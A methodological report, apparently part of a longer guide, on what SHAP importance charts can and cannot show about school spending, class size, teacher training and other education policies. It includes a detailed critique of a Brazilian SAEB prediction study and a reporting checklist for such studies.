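Most evidence on total spending comes from funding changes that resemble experiments. *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy* (Jackson and Mackevicius, 2024) combined evaluations of American policies and found that, on average, an extra $1,000 per pupil each year for four years raised test scores by 0.0316 standard deviations, about 3 points on the same scale, and college attendance by 2.8 percentage points. *Making Money Matter* (2023), a brief from the education advocacy group ExcelinEd, reports that a separate synthesis by Danielle Handel and Eric Hanushek found 0.056 standard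 deviations.

Newer estimates for pandemic aid are close to these averages. Education Research Report's *Federal Pandemic Relief and Academic Recovery* (2024) describes a study of more than 5,000 school districts in 29 states. Each $1,000 per student spent in 2022–23 was associated with gains of 0.0086 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.0049 in reading. Dividing Jackson and Mackevicius's four-year average by four gives 0.0079 per year. Aid that districts had received but not yet spent was unrelated to scores. This supports a causal reading, because if districts that received more aid had a hidden advantage, their unspent aid should have been related to scores too.

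Brookings' *A State-Level Perspective on School Spending and Educational Outcomes* (2025) found that, without controls, the slope of test scores on spending across American states in 2018–19 was about half the average effect in Jackson and Mackevicius. Weber's critique of the report in *NEPC Review* (2025) contrasts this result with a large and growing body of high-quality research that finds positive effects. Unlike Jackson and Mackevicius's estimate, the slope also reflects everything else that differs between high-spending and low-spending states, and a predictive model trained on state data would capture that slope rather than the effect of spending.

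The effects behind these averages vary widely. In *The Distribution of School Spending Impacts*, an earlier version of their work, Jackson and Mackevicius (2021) attributed 76 to 88% of the variation between studies to real differences in effects rather than sampling error. They estimated that a four-year increase in spending would improve test scores or educational attainment more than 90% of the time. The Cato Institute takes similar evidence of variation to mean that nobody can say when more money will help. Both readings are compatible with the numbers, since a policy can nearly always help a little while the size of its effect remains hard to predict. All these studies are American, so the effects are even less certain for a ministry elsewhere.

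### Why a short bar and a useful policy can go together

A predictor's bar in a SHAP importance chart, which shows its mean absolute SHAP value, is short when the predictor varies little between schools, even if the model has learned its effect perfectly. Suppose spending per pupil has a standard deviation of $1,000 between schools, and the model adds 3.2 points for each $1,000, which is the average effect of four years of extra spending in the United States. If spending is normally distributed, its bar is 0.8 × 3.2, or about 2.5 points. By the same calculation, family background, with a slope of 20 points per standard deviation, has a bar of 16 points.

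A ministry can set spending outside the present range. If the effect stayed proportional, an extra $4,000 per pupil in each of four years would add about 13 points, most of the length of the family background bar. No programme could easily change every student's family background by a comparable amount.

Class size works the same way. The Tennessee result amounts to a gain of nearly 3 points for each student removed from a class. If class sizes in a country have a standard deviation of two students, the bar for class size is about 4 points long, but cutting classes by as much as Tennessee did would add 20 points.

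Real charts probably understate the effect of resources even more, because funding often follows need and principals' reports of shortages are noisy. But a short bar does not prove that money would help, because with so little variation in spending, the bar would be short whether the effect per $1,000 was 3 points or zero. Even 3 points is not a large return on four years of an extra $1,000, so the minister's office would still have to compare it with what the same money could do elsewhere.

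### SHAP applied to an estimated effect

Analysts can legitimately use SHAP on effects that have already been estimated well. Suppose the ministry gives extra resources to schools chosen by lottery and wants to know where they help most. A causal forest, which adapts a random forest to estimate effects instead of outcomes, estimates each school's gain. The analyst can then apply SHAP to those estimates.

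If the formula in the ministry's model is correct, the gain is 4 points at a school with an average intake and 10 at a school one unit poorer, and SHAP attributes the extra 6 points to composition. Family background gets a value of zero because it does not change the effect of resources, although it strongly predicts scores. This chart is more useful than a chart of predicted scores for deciding which schools should get the money.

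A SHAP chart of estimated treatment effects does not show which variables the analyst needed to control for. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) shows that a confounder can disappear from such a chart if it shifts the outcomes of treated and untreated cases equally. Suppose extra money adds 5 points to scores in every school, but the schools that receive it have one more unit of need, which lowers their scores by 20 points. The funded schools then score 15 points lower than the others. SHAP gives need a value of zero because the gain is 5 points everywhere, but leaving need out would change the estimated effect from +5 to −15.

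Brockschmidt and colleagues therefore apply the Shapley formula to the bias itself, which is the gap between the observed difference and the effect after full adjustment. In this example the gap is −20 points, and the formula attributes all of it to need. The result can show a ministry which background variables are most important to record in its next evaluation. However, the method assumes that adjusting for all the recorded variables gives the correct effect, so it cannot detect an unrecorded confounder.

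Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, also note that a variable that correlates highly with many others will have a Shapley value near zero even if it predicts the treatment effect well. Six overlapping measures of family background could all look irrelevant to who benefits from extra teaching, so the analyst should assess them as a group. The paper's method tests whether a variable matters for anyone. It assumes that the data include every confounder and that every kind of case had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

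Rehill and Biddle tried several ways of explaining a causal forest that estimated the returns to education from an Australian household survey. They concluded that tools for explaining predictive models work less well on causal ones, and that replacing the forest with a model simple enough to interpret directly increased the error unacceptably. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the extra education, so analysts cannot check each estimated gain against the true one.

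The analyst can still test the forest's estimates as averages over groups of schools. They can train the forest on some of the schools in the lottery and use it to rank the others by predicted gain. If the extra resources did not raise scores more in the top half of that ranking than in the bottom half, the forest's estimates do not identify which schools benefit more, and a SHAP chart of them would describe noise.

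## Judging what a published study can claim

A published study that doesn't measure policy effects can still help a ministry answer questions that are only about a model or its predictions, because those questions don't require causal evidence.

### Questions that SHAP can answer

SHAP is good at exposing errors in the data. Suppose a school district trains a model to predict which students will leave school early, and one predictor is how often a school has forwarded the student's file. Schools forward files after students leave, so this predictor reveals the outcome. Test accuracy would look excellent, and the predictor would probably have the longest bar in the SHAP importance chart, where anyone who knows the records would notice it. SHAP can also expose coding mistakes. If the questionnaire uses 99 for "no answer" and nobody converted it, some students will seem to have 99 siblings,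 and their dots may form a separate clump in the beeswarm plot. When the data include several versions of a leaked variable, SHAP can hide the leak by splitting the credit among them, so the analyst should also look at group totals.

A school district can audit its existing dropout-warning model with marginal SHAP values, because they show which columns the predictions respond to. If postcode ranks high, the district can decide whether it wants the model to use postcode. If attendance drops to the bottom of the chart after a software change, the attendance data may have stopped arriving. If a student's risk score comes mostly from 15 absences, a counsellor who knows the student was in hospital can disregard the warning. The SHAP values don't show why a student might leave or what kind of help would work.

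Sometimes a prediction is enough. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs a forecast. Allocating 500 places in a tutoring programme that is known to work is closer to the umbrella decision. The district needs to know who will fail without tutoring, though it must also assume that these students would benefit at least as much as others.

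Han (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, measured how much a model helps in choosing areas with large broadband shortfalls. The model predicted how far household broadband subscriptions fall short of the national median in 83,359 American census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people. Choosing the 10% of tracts with the largest predicted gaps captured 38.0% of the total national shortfall. Choosing the tracts with the lowest incomes captured 35.2%, choosing at random captured 20.2%, and choosing with perfect knowledge captured 49.8%. The model therefore improved only slightly on choosing by income, which requires no machine learning. The selection did not use SHAP.

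SHAP can also suggest what to study next. Delprato (2025), in *Identifying the Post-Pandemic Determinants of Low Performing Students in Latin America*, proposes following up SHAP results with interviews to find out why students do badly. If school climate ranks high, for example, researchers could ask students what they mean when they call a school unsafe. If the lead turns out to be false, they will have wasted some interviews rather than a national programme.

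### What went into the SAEB comparison

Tertulino and Almeida (2025), in *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance*, joined the student, teacher, school and principal files from SAEB, Brazil's national assessment of basic education. The resulting dataset had 6,482,168 student records from 70,151 schools, covering ninth grade and high school. They trained models to predict whether a student's combined score in Portuguese and mathematics was above or below average. They concluded that the school's socioeconomic level was the dominant predictor and that school-level factors have a greater impact than individual characteristics.

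The paper also rightly states that its model identifies associations, not causality, and acknowledges that discarding incomplete records may have biased the sample. But its conclusion about schools and individuals has a more basic problem than causality, which is how the study sorted its predictors into school and individual ones.

INEP, the institute that runs SAEB, calculates a school's socioeconomic level by averaging its students' socioeconomic scores and assigning the school to one of eight levels. The top "school" predictor therefore measures the composition of the student body. As with the ministry's model, the same chart could have supported a headline about families.

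The comparison also included few individual-level predictors. A selection procedure identified 44 of 98 candidate variables as relevant, and the researchers, with education specialists, reduced these to 17. Their glossary lists 15 predictors and the two test scores. Only six predictors describe the student, and all six concern the home: the number of people and bedrooms, each parent's education, and whether there is a computer and internet access. None describes the student's school career, though Delprato, using PISA data from ten Latin American countries including Brazil, found that repeating a primary grade ranked among the top ten predictors in every country.

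The student's socioeconomic score, which INEP averages, is not on the list either. The credit for family background is split among six answers, and some students do not know their parents' education. Part of the credit for the school's level may therefore be due to the students' own families, as in the dispute over phantom effects. This is an inference from how the variables are built, and group totals would help test it.

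The claim of dominance is also less closely tied to SHAP than the abstract suggests. It comes from a separate ranking based on the random forest's feature importance. When Tertulino and Almeida discuss the SHAP chart, they call the school level "one of the most powerful predictors".

### An accuracy that is hard to believe

The random forest classified 90.2% of test records correctly, while three boosted tree models trained on the same data reached 64.2% (CatBoost), 63.2% (XGBoost) and 62.5% (LightGBM). Tertulino and Almeida attribute the gap mainly to the default settings, since boosted models usually need more tuning, but tuning rarely matters that much. In Han's study, it raised the *R*² of LightGBM by only 0.007, and a random forest was slightly less accurate than XGBoost with default settings.

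A rough calculation shows how unusual 90.2% is. If scores and predictions follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the share of students that a model puts on the correct side of the average is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 62% to 64% corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.15 to 0.19, which is plausible for 15 background variables. An accuracy of 90.2% requires an *R*² of about 0.91. Even the same students' scores on a second test would probably not predict their first scores that well.

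Tertulino and Almeida's data contain 4,636,226 ninth-grade records, but Brazil had only about 3 million births a year when these students were born. The most likely explanation is that many students appear more than once. Teachers were matched to students by class, so a student with one teacher for Portuguese and another for mathematics may have two rows that differ only in the teacher's characteristics.

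The researchers used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and they describe no step that kept rows from the same school or student together. If a student has two rows and one is in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in training, with the same answers and the same outcome. The default random forest in scikit-learn, the Python library they used, keeps splitting until each end point contains only one outcome, so it can memorise individual records. The default boosted trees are too small to do this. XGBoost's, for example, have at most six levels.

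Suppose every student had two rows, and the forest's predictions were always correct for students who also appeared in the training data and as accurate as CatBoost's for the rest. Its accuracy would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 64%, or about 93%. Recognising schools from their characteristics could not raise accuracy that much. If a third of the variance in scores lay between schools, knowing each school's average exactly would give an accuracy of only about 70%.

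This is an inference, and confirming it would require rerunning the analysis. The reported results seem to need checking anyway because of a second discrepancy. The published classification counts give 1,212,977 correct out of 1,296,434, which is 93.6%, not the reported 90.2%.

The researchers could settle this by keeping one row per student, assigning each school entirely to the training or test set, and refitting all four models. If the forest's accuracy fell to about 65%, that would show its SHAP chart describes a model that relies mostly on matching records from its training data. SHAP charts of the boosted models would then be a better guide to what predicts achievement at other schools. Until then, the study supports only the claim that students at schools with better-off intakes more often score above average.

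### Judging a training programme by its SHAP bar

A rise in the SHAP importance of teacher variables would not show that a teacher-training programme was effective, although Tertulino and Almeida suggest that a government could evaluate a national programme by repeating the analysis in later years and looking for such a rise.

Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of adequately trained teachers raises a school's scores by 2 points. At first, 60% of teachers are adequately trained on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across schools. The table gives the marginal bar for teacher training in a linear model that has learned the effect correctly.

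| Situation | Average share of trained teachers | Standard deviation between schools | Change in average score | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 60% | 20 points | – | 3.2 |
| Programme reaches every school and closes most gaps | 90% | 5 points | +6 | 0.8 |
| Programme mainly reaches schools that already had trained teachers | 65% | 30 points | +1 | 4.8 |

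The more successful programme shortens the bar by three-quarters, because schools now differ less. The less successful one lengthens it by half. Even if training had no effect, the bar could lengthen if trained teachers became more concentrated in schools with better-off intakes.

Another difficulty is the outcome variable. The model predicts whether a student is above or below the average, and the average changes with the students' scores. If a programme raised every score by the same amount, the same students would be above average as before, so the outcome variable would not reflect the gain.

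Tertulino and Almeida's advice to school leaders has a similar flaw. They suggest that a principal might reassess staff training if it has little SHAP importance within the school. But the model learned how to use the staff training variable from national data. SHAP values for one school's students apply that national pattern to the school's data, so they do not measure whether the school's own training works.

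A ministry could evaluate the programme directly by introducing it in some municipalities before others, choosing the order by lottery, and comparing scores on a fixed scale.

The researchers mainly recommend sending more money and highly qualified teachers to schools with poorer students. This may be good policy, but the American studies of school spending and class size described earlier are better evidence for it than a SHAP chart.

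### How other studies word their claims

Wang and colleagues found that 42.5% of the papers they reviewed went from describing a model to making claims about the world. In education research, this step often begins with a word like "determinants" or "influences" and ends with a recommendation.

Delprato compares students at the lowest level in all three PISA subjects with students one level higher in all three, and then compares that second group with the next level up. The regional rankings come from two separate models, one with student and family variables and one with school variables. The school model cannot hold a student's family background constant, so some of the importance it assigns to a school's share of disadvantaged students must come from the students' own families. The two rankings therefore cannot show whether families or schools matter more.

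Delprato also profiles students at the extremes, averaging each student's SHAP values and picking those with the highest and lowest averages. Because SHAP values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, this finds the students with the highest and lowest predicted risk. But one student doesn't represent a type of student. In Brazil, for example, the lowest-risk student works for pay every day and has a mother with little education, and in Paraguay, the highest-risk student comes from a family of high socioeconomic status. Delprato accepts that a range of profiles would be better than two extremes.

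Delprato advises changing the lowest group's characteristics until they resemble the next group's, for instance by providing more digital devices. One example is a programme that gave laptops to children in rural Peru, but the randomised trial Delprato cites for it, by Cristia and colleagues (2017), found no effect on mathematics or language scores. Grade repetition raises the same problem as confidence did earlier, because low achievement is a reason for making students repeat a grade.

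Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning and SHAP Method to Identify Key Influences*, studied mathematics scores in six East Asian education systems. Self-efficacy had the largest share of SHAP importance, and they conclude that raising it is an effective way to improve mathematics. They acknowledge in their limitations section, but not in their recommendations, that the method did not fully consider causal relationships between the predictors.

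They also interpreted a low number of mathematics teachers at a school as a shortage. The variable counts all the mathematics teachers at a school, so a small school with plenty of teachers per student would also have a low value. Checking how a variable is defined before reading its bar makes mistakes like this easy to catch.

Other importance measures can also be misread as evidence of what an intervention would achieve. In *Educational improvement through machine learning*, Alkan, Kuzucuk and colleagues (2025) ranked predictors of PISA 2018 results with a random forest instead of SHAP. They promise a significant advantage to policy makers who want better PISA scores. One of their main predictors of science scores is students' awareness of PISA, but publicizing the test is unlikely to teach students science.

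Han is much more careful, and excludes 23 variables on internet use that nearly duplicate the outcome and tests the model on regions and states held out of training. The paper describes its results as predictive associations, notes that the division of credit among correlated predictors such as income, poverty and education is "not uniquely identified", and says certain policies "may warrant investigation".

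Han also tested the ranking by removing the 14 predictors built by combining others. The product of income and education had ranked first in the original model. Without the 14 predictors, *R*² was 0.534 instead of 0.533, but income ranked first and its mean absolute SHAP value rose from 0.018 to 0.030. Han concludes that the product had absorbed credit from its two components. Income and education lead in both versions, so the study makes its main claim about them as a group.

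Han's study still has some weaknesses. Han sorts the tracts into three groups by their SHAP values and calls one "Affordability-Limited", although the data contain no broadband prices. Another clustering method assigned the tracts very differently. Han also does not name a value function. The SHAP values for the full set of tracts come from LightGBM's built-in calculation, which is path-dependent.

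The survey already reports how many households in each tract subscribe to broadband. Han's reason for predicting it anyway is that SHAP shows which factors are associated with each tract's gap. The study's main benefit therefore depends on how SHAP divides credit among overlapping variables, which is the least certain part of the analysis. The study is still reasonable to use as a list of places and questions to investigate.

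### Rewriting the claims

Sarpong and Commey have seen published applied papers claim that a variable caused a prediction, that raising a variable by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, and that one variable is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. By their account, none of these claims holds without strong additional assumptions, although the first is defensible in Janzing and colleagues' narrow sense of "cause".

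The table applies the same test to sentences about schools.

| Sentence as often written | What SHAP supports | What more the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "School socioeconomic level is the main determinant of achievement." | Among the predictors entered, this model's predictions varied most with school socioeconomic level. | Students' earlier scores, correction for measurement error, and changes in intake that have an outside cause, such as a new admission rule |
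| "Schools matter more than families." | The school group got more credit when it included school composition. | Group totals with composition counted as a family variable, and refits on resampled schools |
| "School spending makes little difference." | Given the other predictors, differences in spending between these schools changed the predictions little. | Differences in funding that are unrelated to students' needs |
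| "Raising self-efficacy would raise mathematics scores." | Students who reported more self-efficacy had higher predicted scores. | A trial of a programme that builds self-efficacy, with later test scores |
| "One more unit of resources would raise this student's score by the SHAP value." | This student's resources moved the prediction by that many points, relative to the background sample. | For the prediction, rerunning the model with one more unit; for the score, a causal estimate |
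| "The model treats boys and girls alike." | With a marginal SHAP value of zero for every student, the predictions do not respond to the sex column. | Conditional SHAP values to look for proxies, and error rates for boys and girls |
| "She will drop out because of her absences." | Her absences raised her predicted risk above that of the background sample. | A conversation with the student and her teachers |
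| "Teacher training has become more important, so the programme worked." | The predictions vary more with teacher training than they used to. | Scores from similar schools with and without the programme |

The modest wording in the middle column assumes that the study used a marginal value function and a suitable background sample, and that the model predicts well for new schools. If any of these assumptions is false, even that wording may be too strong.

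### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that a study should report so that others can reproduce and interpret its attributions. They describe the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. In a one-paragraph example for a credit-risk model, they specify the 14 predictors, the marginal value function and a background of 1,000 cases, and warn that two of the predictors have a correlation of 0.71.

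The table adapts the ten items to school data and adds an eleventh, on the wording of conclusions. The last column applies the items to the SAEB study. Readers with little time can start with items 1, 3 and 4, because they need these to tell whether the model works on new schools and what the bars measure.

| Item | What a study of school data should report | Tertulino and Almeida |
|---|---|---|
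| 1. Model and outcome | Type of model and settings, outcome, unit of the SHAP values, use of survey weights, accuracy on schools left out of training | Model, settings and outcome given; no unit, weights or split by school |
| 2. Predictors | How each predictor was built, which ones overlap, and how categories or groups were combined | Glossary given; overlap not discussed |
| 3. Background sample | Which students or schools it contains, how many, and how the analyst drew them | Not given |
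| 4. Value function | Marginal, conditional or path-dependent | Not given |
| 5. Computation | Software version, explainer, and the number of sampled combinations if the method samples | Explainer not named |
| 6. Guarantees | Whether the shares add up to the prediction, and whether an unused predictor can get credit | Not given |
| 7. Randomness | Random seeds, number of runs, and the spread of each bar | 20,000 records explained; no seeds or spread |
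| 8. Sanity check | A refit after shuffling the outcome among students, which should destroy the original ranking | None described |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Accuracy lost after dropping the top predictors and refitting; rankings across resampled schools and types of model | Four models compared on accuracy, but SHAP applied only to the forest |
| 10. Known problems | Which distortions are likely in these data, such as split credit, unrealistic combinations or noisy measures | Acknowledges association, discarded records and data from a single point in time |
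| 11. Wording | For each policy recommendation, evidence from outside the model that the policy works | Cites related research, but gives no estimate of a policy effect |
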